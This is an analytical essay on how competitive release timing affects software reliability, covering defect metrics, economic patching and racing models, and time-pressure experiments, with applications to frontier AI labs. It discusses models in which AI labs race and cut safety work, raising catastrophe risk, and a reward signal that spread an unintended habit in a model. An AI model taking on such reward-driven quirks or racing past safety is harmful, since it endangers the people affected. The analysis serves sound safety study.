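# Competitive release timing and the reliability and safety of software, with its lessons for frontier AI models

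## What release timing is and how software failures are counted

Release timing is the choice of when to give users a product or a new version of it. This choice is less final for software than for most goods. A car maker that sells cars with bad brakes has to get them back into a workshop, while a software maker can often send a fix over the internet within days. Companies with rivals have a reason to release early. The question is whether early release leaves users with more faults and more harm, or whether later repair makes up the difference. The same question now applies to the most capable AI models, whose makers compete closely.

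There is no obvious answer, because an early release has had less testing but also reaches users sooner. Users run software on machines and in combinations that no test team would think of, so the maker may learn of some faults earlier than it would have in the laboratory. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014), a study of the Firefox web browser, describes a similar dispute over frequent releases. Supporters expect quicker feedback and less pressure on developers to rush half-finished features into a release. Critics expect too little time to test and a growing backlog of unsorted fault reports. In August 2011, Firefox had about 2,600 reports that no one had touched since the release of Firefox 4 five months before.

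### Three things called speed

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three situations.

Time pressure means having less time than a task seems to need. A team whose tax program must be ready when the filing season opens is under time pressure even if it has no competitor. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found two kinds of definition. Some researchers mean a person's sense that time is scarce, which they measure with questionnaires. Others mean a compressed schedule. One measure of compression subtracts the time agreed with the customer from the time the project should need, then divides the result by the time it should need, so a ten-month job due in eight months scores 0.2. The usual cause of time pressure appears to be a bad cost estimate rather than competition.

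A release cycle is the interval between one planned version and the next. Google's Chrome browser went from a four-week cycle to a two-week one on September 8, 2026, as Mason and Ravichandran (2026) announced in *Fresher features, faster fixes*. Each version can contain less when the cycle is shorter, so the work need not be hurried. Mason and Ravichandran make roughly this case in a passage that appears in Help Net Security's *Google speeds up Chrome updates with new security-focused release cycle*, where they say that smaller releases disrupt less and are easier to debug afterwards.

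Racing means releasing a product earlier than one otherwise would because a rival may release first. For example, a phone maker is racing if it hears of a competitor's spring launch and moves its own forward by a month, even if its engineers work normal hours and it won't release another phone for two years. By launching early, it gives up a month of testing.

These kinds of speed can occur together. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, moved to a six-week release cycle partly because it was losing users to Chrome. But a finding about one kind of speed does not necessarily apply to the others. Harvey writes in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* that research by DORA, a long-running programme on how teams deliver software, has repeatedly shown that speed and stability are not tradeoffs. DORA measures speed by how often a team puts changes into service, how long each change takes to get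 there and how fast the team recovers from a failed one. A team could do well on all three without ever having moved a launch date to beat a competitor. Likewise, an experiment that gives programmers half the usual time can show how people work under time pressure, but not how much testing a company would sacrifice to release first, since the company might drop features instead.

### One version from code to patch

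Khomh and colleagues described in detail the process behind Firefox 6, which Mozilla released on August 16, 2011. Developers checked their code in to a shared store, and each check-in set off automated tests. The new version then passed through a series of channels, spending about six weeks in each. Roughly 100,000 people used the first channel, a million the second and ten million the third, before the version went out to more than 100 million. This is an early form of staged deployment, which means giving a new version to some users before others, with a check at each step. The short release cycle is easy to misread, because users got a new Firefox every six weeks but each version took at least eighteen weeks to reach them.

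A defect is a fault in the code, whether or not it has caused trouble yet. An incident is an event in which the product fails or causes harm. When Firefox crashed, it sent Mozilla a report giving the version, the state of the program at the point of failure and how long it had been running. Mozilla's server grouped similar reports into types, quality staff ranked the types by frequency, and testers filed bug reports for the most common ones. A rare defect could therefore wait a long time for attention. Detection lag is the time between when a defect first affects users and when the maker notices it.

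A patch is a change that repairs a defect after release. At Mozilla, once a developer had written a patch and a colleague had approved it, it went through the same channels as other code. Mozilla could put out an unscheduled release for urgent problems. Firefox 6 received two minor updates, 6.0.1 and 6.0.2, before Firefox 7 replaced it on September 27. When no patch is ready, a software maker may be able to return users to an earlier version, which is called a rollback.

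### What the common measures count and what they miss

Nobody can count all the defects in a large program, so researchers count the ones that people have found and reported. That count depends on many things besides the quality of the code.

The oldest measure is defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. A program of 200,000 lines with 300 known defects has a density of 1.5 defects per thousand lines. Density lets people compare large and small programs, but it counts a misspelt menu the same as a fault that erases files, and any problem with the defect count also affects the density.

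The worst of those problems is the number of users. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (Herraiz, Shihab and colleagues, 2011) examined more than 13,000 packages in Debian, a free collection of software whose users can volunteer a record of what they install. The study sorted the packages into five equal groups by number of installations. The median number of reported defects rose from 3 in the least-installed group to 6, 8, 12 and finally 31 in the most-installed group. Age did not explain the pattern, since it reappeared, more weakly, when the study counted only recent installations and defects that developers had fixed in 2010. Widely installed packages sometimes had many reports and sometimes few, but rarely installed ones almost never had many, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a little-used program is reliable.

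Herraiz and colleagues conceded that popular packages might also be more complex, which would give them more real defects. Dey and Mockus (2020), in *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric*, checked this on a different collection, 520 JavaScript packages. Packages with more downloads had more reported problems even after they controlled for several measures of complexity.

A company that releases first may win more users, who will then report more faults in its product even if its code is as good as a later competitor's.

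A crash rate deals with part of this by dividing the number of crashes by users, days or hours of use. Dey and Mockus studied telephone apps from Avaya and found that the number of new users was the main influence on the number of crashes. On the Android app, crashes rose almost in proportion to new users. On the iPhone app, they rose in proportion to new users raised to the power 1.6, so twice as many new users went with about three times as many crashes. Dey and Mockus recommend crashes per user as the fairer measure, and found that it did not depend on how long or how often people used the apps.

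The choice of divisor can change how versions rank. In the Firefox data, version 3.6 had almost twice as many crash-related bugs after release as version 8. But version 3.6 had been out for much longer before its successor was released, and when Khomh and colleagues divided each version's count by the days until the next release, version 8 had the highest rate of any version. Even an adjusted crash rate misses failures that leave the program running, such as an invoice added up wrongly or a leaked password.

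Security researchers have their own count. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit, and publicly disclosed ones usually receive a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. The numbers were for identification only, as Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confusing Value with Enumeration*, yet people routinely use them to score products against each other. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, wrote as maintainers of two vulnerability databases who had grown tired of this. They describe four sources of bias:

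- Selection: researchers choose which software to examine and which kinds of flaw to look for.
- Publication: not every finding comes out.
- Abstraction: the same ten flaws may get one identifier in one database and ten in another.
- Measurement: people misjudge whether a flaw is real, or how severe it is.

A single researcher can noticeably change the number of flaws reported. In August 2008, one researcher with a simple method for finding flaws in how software handles links between files caused a visible spike in a ten-year series of counts. Another, well known for finding flaws in industrial control systems, stopped publishing them to give a new business an edge, and the resulting drop in reports would have looked like an improvement in the software.

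The same thing is now happening on a much larger scale. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news story about the findings of Google's threat researchers. By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. Better searching is a likelier explanation than software becoming twice as faulty in seven months, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) credits AI with changing the pace of discovery. Using this count to compare a product from 2024 with one from 2026 would therefore mostly measure differences in search effort. Severity scores are no longer a dependable solution, because NIST, the US standards agency, has stopped aiming to analyse every entry in its national database. After submissions grew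 by 263% between 2020 and 2025, it now gives priority to those that meet certain criteria.

Disclosure figures also count defects, only a small share of which lead to incidents. Greig reports that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Companies that run online services often prefer the change failure rate, the share of changes put into service that cause a failure needing repair. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) defines these failures as deployments that require immediate intervention, which leaves out faults that do slow damage for months. The rate also doesn't show how many failures users experience. If one team makes 200 small changes a month and 4% fail, its users experience eight failures. If another team makes four large changes and one fails, its rate is 25%, but its users experience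 only one failure. The first team's failures may well be milder, but the rate doesn't measure severity. Harvey warns that teams will game any metric that becomes a target, and that comparing a mobile app with a mainframe system can mislead. The definitions have also changed since DORA's first study in 2014, so rates from different years may not be comparable.

For cars, medical devices and other physical products, researchers often count recalls, in which a maker has to take back or repair goods already sold. A recall at least suggests that someone thought the fault was serious. But the number of recalls depends on how strict the regulator is and how forthcoming the company is, and it excludes faults that the maker quietly fixes in the next update.

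### Why a raw link between racing and faults proves little

If products launched into fierce competition have more reported faults, the cause may be rushed development or confounding. Ambitious products tend to attract more rivals, be harder to build and have more users. The difficulty would lead to more defects, and the additional users would report more of them, even if nobody rushed.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration of how to deal with this problem. It studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and who get most of the credit only if they publish first. Each team weighs the gain in quality from letting a project mature against the risk that someone else will publish first. Proteins at the 90th percentile of scientific potential were 60% more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished the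 more promising proteins sooner, and the results scored lower on objective measures of quality.

Hill and Stein tested whether quality was lower for promising proteins simply because they were harder. Adjusting directly for complexity made little difference. They then compared competing scientists with government-funded groups whose mission was to cover a wide range of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell more steeply with promise among the competing scientists, whereas difficulty alone should have produced the same decline in both. Finally, they ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who believed they had more competition worked faster and made fewer quality checks. Together, these results are strong evidence that racing itself lowers quality, at least in science. Studies of software rarely have a similar comparison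 group of developers who build the same kind of product but do not much mind releasing second.

Time pressure is also hard to study because defects can cause it. Kuutila and colleagues cite earlier work by Ebert and Jones, who observed that programs full of defects get stuck in testing because they do not work. This delays the schedule and leaves the team rushing to meet the deadline. A researcher who arrives at the end finds a rushed team and a bad product, but in this case the defects came before the rush.

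Studies of release cycles have trouble separating the effect of the cycle from the effects of other changes made at the same time. A Mozilla engineer told Khomh and colleagues that the company had changed its release cycle just as it began large projects on memory use, performance and crashes. The engineer could not say which of these changes had affected the figures.

### How faults in a frontier model differ

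A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The service around it is ordinary software, so when it fails, a developer can find the faulty instruction that a person or tool wrote and change it. The model's own behaviour comes from training, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs score well, so developers can seldom fix a failure in the model by correcting a line of code.

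OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI contrasts this with model bugs that show up as a sudden drop in a test score and can be traced to a specific change. The goblin habit developed gradually over several generations of models, and any single mention could seem charming. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. A reward signal in that personality's training happened to favour such metaphors, and a feedback loop then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI fixed the problem by switching off the personality and removing the reward.

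None of the measures above would have caught the fault, because nothing crashed, no attacker gained anything, and no deployment needed immediate intervention. The fault existed only as a frequency across many answers. The same is true of more dangerous faults, such as a model occasionally giving harmful instructions. If a model misbehaves in one answer in a thousand, a tester who tries a thousand independent prompts still has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about three thousand prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

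## Economic models of when a firm should release

Economic models can show when an early release would be profitable, which suggests what to look for in data, but they can't show how many defects real companies release. The relevant kinds are patching models, in which a firm chooses how much to repair before release and how much afterwards, and racing models, in which a firm fears that a rival will release first. The models differ on whether competition improves or worsens release timing.

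### Repairing after release

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that can release a product early with many defects and pay to fix them later. The results depend on what a patch costs. A software company pays programmers to write the patch, and sending it to a million customers then costs little more than sending it to a thousand, whereas a car maker has to pay for each car it repairs.

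The trade-off can be put in one line. This is a simplified illustration and not the paper's own equation:

profit = N × [v(T − t) − d(1 − p)B(t)] − K(p)

There are N customers. The firm releases at time t, and the product becomes obsolete at time T. Each month of use is worth v to a customer. B(t) is the number of defects left at release, which falls the longer the firm tests. The firm later patches a share p of these defects, and each defect it never patches costs a customer d. For now, the firm can charge customers everything the product is worth to them. The cost of patching, K(p), is the only term that N does not multiply.

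Suppose the product has a life of 24 months, a month of use is worth $10, and an unpatched defect costs each customer $1. Testing starts with 100 defects and halves the number every month. If the firm can't patch, its best release time is 2.8 months, with about 14 defects left. If it can patch half of the defects, its best release time is 1.8 months, with about 29 defects left. Patching then reduces those to about 14, the same number as before, but customers get the product a month sooner.

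That extra month is worth $10 to each customer. If patching costs $50,000, releasing early and patching later is worthwhile for a firm with more than 5,000 customers. A firm with 2,000 customers should test for another month instead. This is why a larger market favours an earlier release with more defects and more patching, as Arora and colleagues found. For physical goods, the cost of repair also grows with the number of customers, and they found that market size then has no effect on quality.

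The illustration leaves out the cost of testing and the harm defects do before they are patched. That harm could be small for a misaligned button and very large for a flaw that lets attackers in.

Arora and colleagues also concluded that a monopolist releases later and with fewer defects than would be best for society, because it usually charges a high price and sells to fewer people. Suppose 8,000 people would use the program if it were nearly free, but the firm earns more by charging a price that only 4,000 will pay. Patching costs $50,000 and would be worth $80,000 to the larger group. It is worth at most $40,000 to the monopolist, which therefore skips it and tests for another month. The product has fewer defects at release, but customers have waited a month for a benefit that patching could have provided more cheaply.

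In an earlier working paper with the same title, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a rival firm to the model. The firm whose product offers customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. It also releases with more defects and spends more on patching. If monopolists release too late, some of this shift toward earlier release is an improvement.

Early release can also help a firm find defects. August and Niculescu (2013) model this effect in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*. Before release, the firm's testers find a fixed fraction of the remaining defects per unit of time. After release, users find the defects instead, and the fraction grows with the number of users who send in error reports. Users of a popular program can therefore find its defects faster than the firm's testers would.

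August and Niculescu found cases where better error reporting should lead a firm to release later rather than earlier. Reports cost money to process, and every defect reduces the firm's goodwill in proportion to the number of people using the program. A defect found while the program has few users therefore does less damage than the same defect found a year later, when it has more.

### When the vendor runs the software

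These economic models mostly describe software that customers install on their own machines. The developer of a hosted AI model runs it on its own computers and can replace it for everyone at once. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) compared the two arrangements. It found that a vendor that runs its own software makes the most profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller share of them, even though it bears more of the cost of defects.

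A vendor of installed software also loses money from defects, because customers who expect them will pay less. Making the vendor pay for defects instead of the customer therefore won't necessarily make the vendor more careful. Choudhary and Zhang also found that the hosting vendor makes more profit, and that more defects remain after patching than with installed software, though possibly still fewer than would be socially efficient.

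That last finding is easy to misuse in an argument about AI. When a payroll program fails, most of the harm falls on the vendor and its customers, but if a hosted AI model helps someone break into a hospital's network, most of it falls on patients who aren't the vendor's customers. A vendor that considers only harm to itself and its customers will then tolerate too many defects. The finding about earlier release probably applies better to AI, since it concerns the vendor's own profit.

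### The race to be first

In a racing model, two firms start work at the same time on similar products. Quality, q(t), rises with time, but more and more slowly. A firm that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × q(t) × market share,

where r is the discount rate, which makes later income worth less. The first firm to release gets a market share of α, which is more than one half, and the other gets 1 − α. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this model to AI companies, adapting a 1985 model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole.

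Qi's worked example uses q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt), so quality starts at zero and approaches one. With γ = 1, a discount rate of r = 0.1, and time measured in years, a firm with no rival keeps working as long as quality is growing by more than 10% a year. It releases at t = ln((γ + r)/r)/γ = ln 11, or about 2.40 years, when quality is 0.91 and the discounted value of the whole market is 0.715.

With a rival in the market and α at 0.6, if both firms plan to release at 2.40 years, each expects half the market, worth 0.358. A firm that releases a day earlier gets 60% of it, worth about 0.429. But its rival can reason the same way and release a day before that. The planned date keeps getting earlier until releasing first is no better than releasing second.

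A firm that has already lost the race has no more reason to hurry, so it waits until 2.40 years and earns (1 − α) × 0.715. Leading and following therefore pay equally when

α × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = (1 − α) × 0.715.

With α = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.286, and the two sides are equal at t ≈ 0.72. Other values of α give these results:

| Market share of the first firm | First release (years) | Quality at first release |
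|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

If the first firm gets even slightly more of the market, 55% instead of 50%, it releases more than a year earlier.

Qi also calculates the best release time for society. He counts the value of each product to its users and subtracts a harm of (1 − q)², so poor products do disproportionate damage. This gives a best time of 2.64 years. A firm without a rival would release only about three months before that, so in this example competition causes nearly all of the premature release.

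### How far to trust the race model

Qi's main proposition contradicts his worked example. The proposition has both firms releasing at the early date, but in the example the second firm waits until 2.40 years. Only the example can be right. With α = 0.6, two firms that both release at 0.72 years split the market and earn 0.238 each, but either could earn 0.286 by waiting.

The estimated harm from the race depends on when the second firm releases. With α = 0.7, Qi puts the total value to society at about −0.59, assuming both firms release at 0.38 years. If the second firm waits until 2.40 years, the same formula gives about +0.06. That is still well below the best possible figure of about 0.71, but users get one hurried product and one good one.

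The market shares are also hard to believe. With α = 0.8, the first product has a quality of 0.18 and the second 0.91, yet the first firm keeps 80% of the market. That might happen if customers were locked in, for example by years of records stored in the first firm's format, but it is less plausible for a chatbot that users can leave in a minute. If customers move to better products, being first is worth less and firms have more reason to wait.

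A similar problem affects Qi's claim that more competitors make the race worse. With α = 0.6, adding a third firm moves the first release up from 0.72 to 0.28 years. But this assumes that the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market however many rivals it has, and that the others divide the rest. Adding firms therefore reduces only the payoff from losing the race.

Perhaps the model's most important omission is patching, because it assumes that a product keeps its release-day quality forever. Suppose instead that each firm can later make up half of whatever quality its product lacked at release, at no cost, and that customers pay for the repaired quality. Releases in the example then come ln 2, or about 0.69, years earlier, but no earlier than the start of the work. Without a rival, a firm releases at 1.70 years instead of 2.40. With α = 0.6, the first release moves from 0.72 years to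 about 0.025, when the product barely works. With α = 0.7 or 0.8, the first firm releases at time zero.

With α = 0.6, the quality of the first product after repair is 0.51, the same as without patching. The first firm has used the whole benefit of patching to release sooner, and users have a much worse product until the repairs arrive. The exact equality depends on the formula for quality and fails once the release time reaches zero. Real repairs also cost money. But the example shows that being able to patch doesn't necessarily protect users from a race, because it also makes an early release less costly for the firm.

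Finally, Qi assumes that a better product is a safer one. This is reasonable if a firm that delays release spends the extra time on testing. But an AI company may spend it making its model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if it malfunctions or is misused. We can then infer little about safety from release timing unless we also know how the company used the time.

### Would a compulsory wait lower quality?

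Qi argues that requiring firms to wait a fixed period between announcing a finished product and releasing it would lead them to release worse products. Firms would announce earlier to keep their place in the race, and they couldn't change the product during the wait.

As Qi says, the claim depends on the product staying unchanged during review. A drug company can't reformulate a drug while the regulator is assessing it, and he assumes AI models would face a similar restriction. He accepts that the delay might do no harm if developers could keep improving the model.

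But the claim fails even if the product is frozen. With α = 0.6 and a compulsory wait of 0.3 years, Qi's formula has the first firm announce at 0.42 years, with a quality of 0.34, so that it can still release at 0.72 years. The firm would then earn 0.19, while a rival that took its time would earn 0.28, so no firm would want to be first.

The mistake is in the algebra. The wait delays both firms' income by the same 0.3 years, so it reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same proportion and leaves the comparison between them unchanged. The first firm still announces at 0.72 years with a quality of 0.51, but it releases at 1.02 years, so users get the same product later. If the firm had been free to keep working during the wait, it could have raised quality to 0.64.

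If work can continue during the wait, firms announce 0.3 years earlier and still release at 0.72 years. The rule has an effect only if the wait is longer than the first firm would have taken anyway. A one-year wait would raise the quality of the first release to at least 0.63.

Neither version allows the review to find anything. In practice, a compulsory wait would mainly be meant to let outside testers look for faults, and its value would depend on whether they found any and whether the developer then had to fix them. Qi prefers a minimum quality standard, which works well in his model because the regulator can observe quality perfectly. A standard would be much harder to apply to an AI model with faults that show up in one answer in a thousand.

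### Races that risk a shared disaster

Other models of AI competition cover a danger that could ruin every firm, including those that lose. These models are mostly about how fast firms develop AI or how much safety work they skip, rather than when they release a finished AI system, but they are still useful for judging whether competitors could agree to slow down.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

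The result depends on how much the teams mind losing to each other. This enmity, e, is 0 if a team is just as happy for its rival to win safely, and 1 if it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the weaker team would cut its own safety far enough to win. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% when e = 1 and 60% when e = 0.5, because the safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

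Armstrong and colleagues found that adding more teams can increase the danger. They also found that teams take more risk when they know more about each other, which seems to be an argument for secrecy.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, between 0 for a pause and 1 for full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, somewhere in between. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate b with its rival's. What happens depends on the level of risk:

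- Below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because both earn more by racing.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both would be better off at a safe pace, but each will still race if it expects the other to.
- Above (1 − g)a, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

For example, with a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the result depends on trust and on whether each firm can see what the other is doing. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If that delay is long enough, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.

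The two models give different results on openness because their firms can respond to information in different ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can only cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. Openness probably helps only if competitors can still change course after they see what the others have done.

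Even then, faster information isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, presents a related model in which a firm that stops can't start again. When firms learn of a rival's decision sooner, each can be tempted to wait for the other to stop first, but when they learn of it very quickly, stopping becomes attractive again.

The size of the disaster may matter less than expected. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. Because the harm is the same whether a firm leads or follows, it doesn't affect the firm's decision, and firms race however terrible the disaster would be. A firm that holds back gains no safety if its rival is about to go ahead anyway. The harm does affect the decision if holding back makes the rival more likely to hold back too, as it can in Fudenberg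 and Koh's model.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large these effects might be. It models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from one to the other. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

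The difference comes from how much extra safety a lab demands before it will accept another month of delay. Under the common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, by at least 0.25 percentage points. This equals r, the monthly discount rate. For N competing labs, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percentage points, or 33 times as high.

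The first term is there because each lab ignores the risk that it imposes on the others. The second comes from the contest for the prize. Gan measured the importance of the contest by removing it from the model and seeing how much of the gap in catastrophe risk disappeared. The answer depends on whether he removed the contest before or after making labs count all of the risk that they create:

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Share due to contest, removed first | Share due to contest, removed second | Average |
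|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the risk it creates is also more easily tempted by the prize.

None of these figures is an estimate of what real labs are doing. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that competing labs put half of their computing power into research and chose κ to match, so the calculation doesn't test whether the prize really has that much influence. No value of κ produces that split if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%. The direction of the results is more useful than the number of months.

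One of those results resembles the effect of patching. When Gan made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to 63% if the labs had kept the same research effort. But they put more computing power into research, and the chance fell only to 66%. The labs traded part of the safety gain for speed, though a much smaller part than the firms in the patching example did.

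### What data could show

The patching models predict that products with more customers will come out earlier, with more defects and more patching. Raw defect counts can't test this, because they also rise with the number of users. A better test would use the time firms spent testing, or the defects they knew about on release day. The models also predict that the effect of market size will disappear for products that are expensive to repair one by one.

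The racing models predict that the first product will be worse than later ones, and that the gap will be larger where being first is more valuable. Hill and Stein's work on proteins tests a similar prediction for science. For companies, it would be useful to compare markets where customers can switch easily with markets where they can't.

Release dates are a weaker test. Qi cites four frontier models that came out within about a week in November 2025 as evidence for his economic model. But once the contradiction in the economic model is removed, it predicts a gap between the first and second releases. Companies might also release together for other reasons, such as getting access to the same new chips at about the same time.

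The patching and racing models differ most clearly on monopoly. In Arora and colleagues' model, a monopolist releases later than is best for society, so a rival could improve its timing. In Qi's model, a monopolist releases slightly too early, and a rival makes this much worse. Data on release dates alone can't show which model is right, because both predict that competition leads to earlier releases with more defects.

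The models differ on whether the product released early catches up in reliability. In Arora and colleagues' two-firm model, the firm that releases early also spends more on patching, so its product should catch up. In Qi's model it never does. Researchers could test this by comparing competing products' failures per user for a year or two after release. If the early product's disadvantage soon disappears, and its defects did little damage in the meantime, releasing early may have been worthwhile. If the gap persists, or if the worst damage comes before the patches, the race to release has harmed users.

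## Experiments on time pressure and on racing a rival

In the economic models, a firm with less time to test releases more defects, and a firm with a rival gives itself less time. Experimenters can check both assumptions on individual people by giving some participants less time, or a competitor, and comparing their work with that of the other participants.

### Working against the clock

Kuutila and colleagues screened 5,414 sources and selected 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that time pressure makes developers more productive but lowers the quality of their work. Many of the papers rest on interviews, surveys or simulations, so Kuutila and colleagues separately tallied experiments and company data that measured results directly. In this tally, seven papers found that time pressure raised efficiency, two found that it lowered efficiency, and two found a gain that became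 a loss when the pressure grew too heavy. Nine papers found that quality declined, and three found that it improved.

The tally counts each paper by the direction of its result, however weak. One study that found lower quality covered 31 company projects and had a p-value of 0.4, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time. Two of the three papers that found an improvement had results too small to distinguish from no difference. The third measured defects relative to project size, but its result is a correlation that doesn't adjust for other differences between the projects, such as complexity.

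The effect also depends on the kind of work. In an experiment on writing database queries, people with less time didn't work faster and got fewer queries right. The researchers suggested that the participants had no good way to speed up. In a case study at a telecom company, time pressure was the stated cause of 40% of all defects. The share was 70% for faulty algorithms but 17% for functions that were missing or did the wrong thing.

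Kuutila and colleagues also conclude that the effect of time pressure depends on people's knowledge, though the studies found opposite patterns. In accounting, professionals did better under time pressure and students did worse. In an experiment on software maintenance, time pressure improved the performance of less knowledgeable participants by 16% and that of more knowledgeable ones by only 6%.

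### An experiment on finding defects

Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, in *Time Pressure* (2014), tested 54 volunteers from a software engineering course in Finland. The students read a specification, which describes what a program should do. They wrote test cases from it and listed any defects they noticed in it. For example, a cash machine's specification might omit what should happen when the machine runs out of money.

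One group worked under pressure in the first session and the other group in the second. Most students attended both sessions, which gave 97 sets of results. The paper doesn't report random assignment, but a difference in ability between the groups matters less because most students worked under both conditions. Both groups worked on the cash machine specification first and the online shop specification second, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the specification.

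Students under time pressure had their score multiplied by a number that started at 1.8 after five minutes and fell by 0.02 every minute. Finishing in 45 minutes left the score unchanged, and taking 85 minutes cut it to a fifth. There was no fixed time limit, because it might not have put pressure on fast students and might have made slow ones give up. The stakes were low, since the experiment counted for only 3.6% of the course's points.

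| Average result | Under pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Test-case score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

The gains per hour are too large to attribute to chance. The drop in defects found is not statistically significant, but pressure may still have done harm, because the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a small gain. A second analysis that accounted for the two specifications gave a p-value of 0.068 for the drop.

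Time pressure can raise the number of defects found per hour and still leave more of them unfound, because reviewers tend to find the obvious ones first. Suppose a specification has ten defects, and a reviewer finds four in the first half-hour, two in the second and one in the third. Stopping after the first half-hour gives a rate of eight per hour but leaves six defects, while continuing for the full hour and a half lowers the rate to fewer than five per hour and leaves only three. The hurried reviewer's higher rate doesn't reflect better work, and more defects reach users.

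Mäntylä and colleagues interpret the drop in much the same way, attributing any loss to students having less time and not to their being worse at the task. Students who spent longer found more defects, but those who felt more hurried didn't find fewer. Students under pressure did, however, write equally good test cases in roughly 30% less time, so some of the time the other students spent on them was unnecessary.

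Mäntylä and colleagues also checked whether experience mattered. Students who had worked in the software industry found 4.8 defects under time pressure and 4.2 without it, while the rest found 4.1 under pressure and 5.1 without it. That fits the idea that experts cope better with pressure, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

A company could use the hours it saves for more testing. In an earlier experiment on manual testing, described by Kuutila and colleagues, each hurried tester found fewer defects than an unhurried one. But the researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately would find 71% more defects for the same total effort. The hurried and unhurried testers worked in different settings, though, and someone would have to sort out the duplicate reports. Still, doubling the number of testers may make up for much of what a company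 loses by halving its testing period.

There is less evidence on programming itself. Mäntylä and colleagues mention a 2001 experiment in which Jørgensen and Sjøberg created pressure by giving participants a low expectation of how long the work should take. The participants spent less time on it and made more errors. This method resembles an office schedule based on a bad estimate more closely than a shrinking bonus does, but the experiment is weak evidence because it had only ten participants.

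Developers can also meet a deadline by doing worse work where nobody will look. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, ran two laboratory experiments to test a game-theoretical model of such shortcuts. The model predicts that developers take fewer shortcuts when unrealistic deadlines are very common. The likely reason is that when everyone keeps missing deadlines, missing one is weak evidence about a developer's ability, so developers have less to hide. As predicted, participants who saw unrealistic deadlines as ever-present took fewer shortcuts. But this depends on there being little penalty for lateness, and in a race to release, a late company can lose its lead even if its managers forgive the delay.

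### A game about unsafe development

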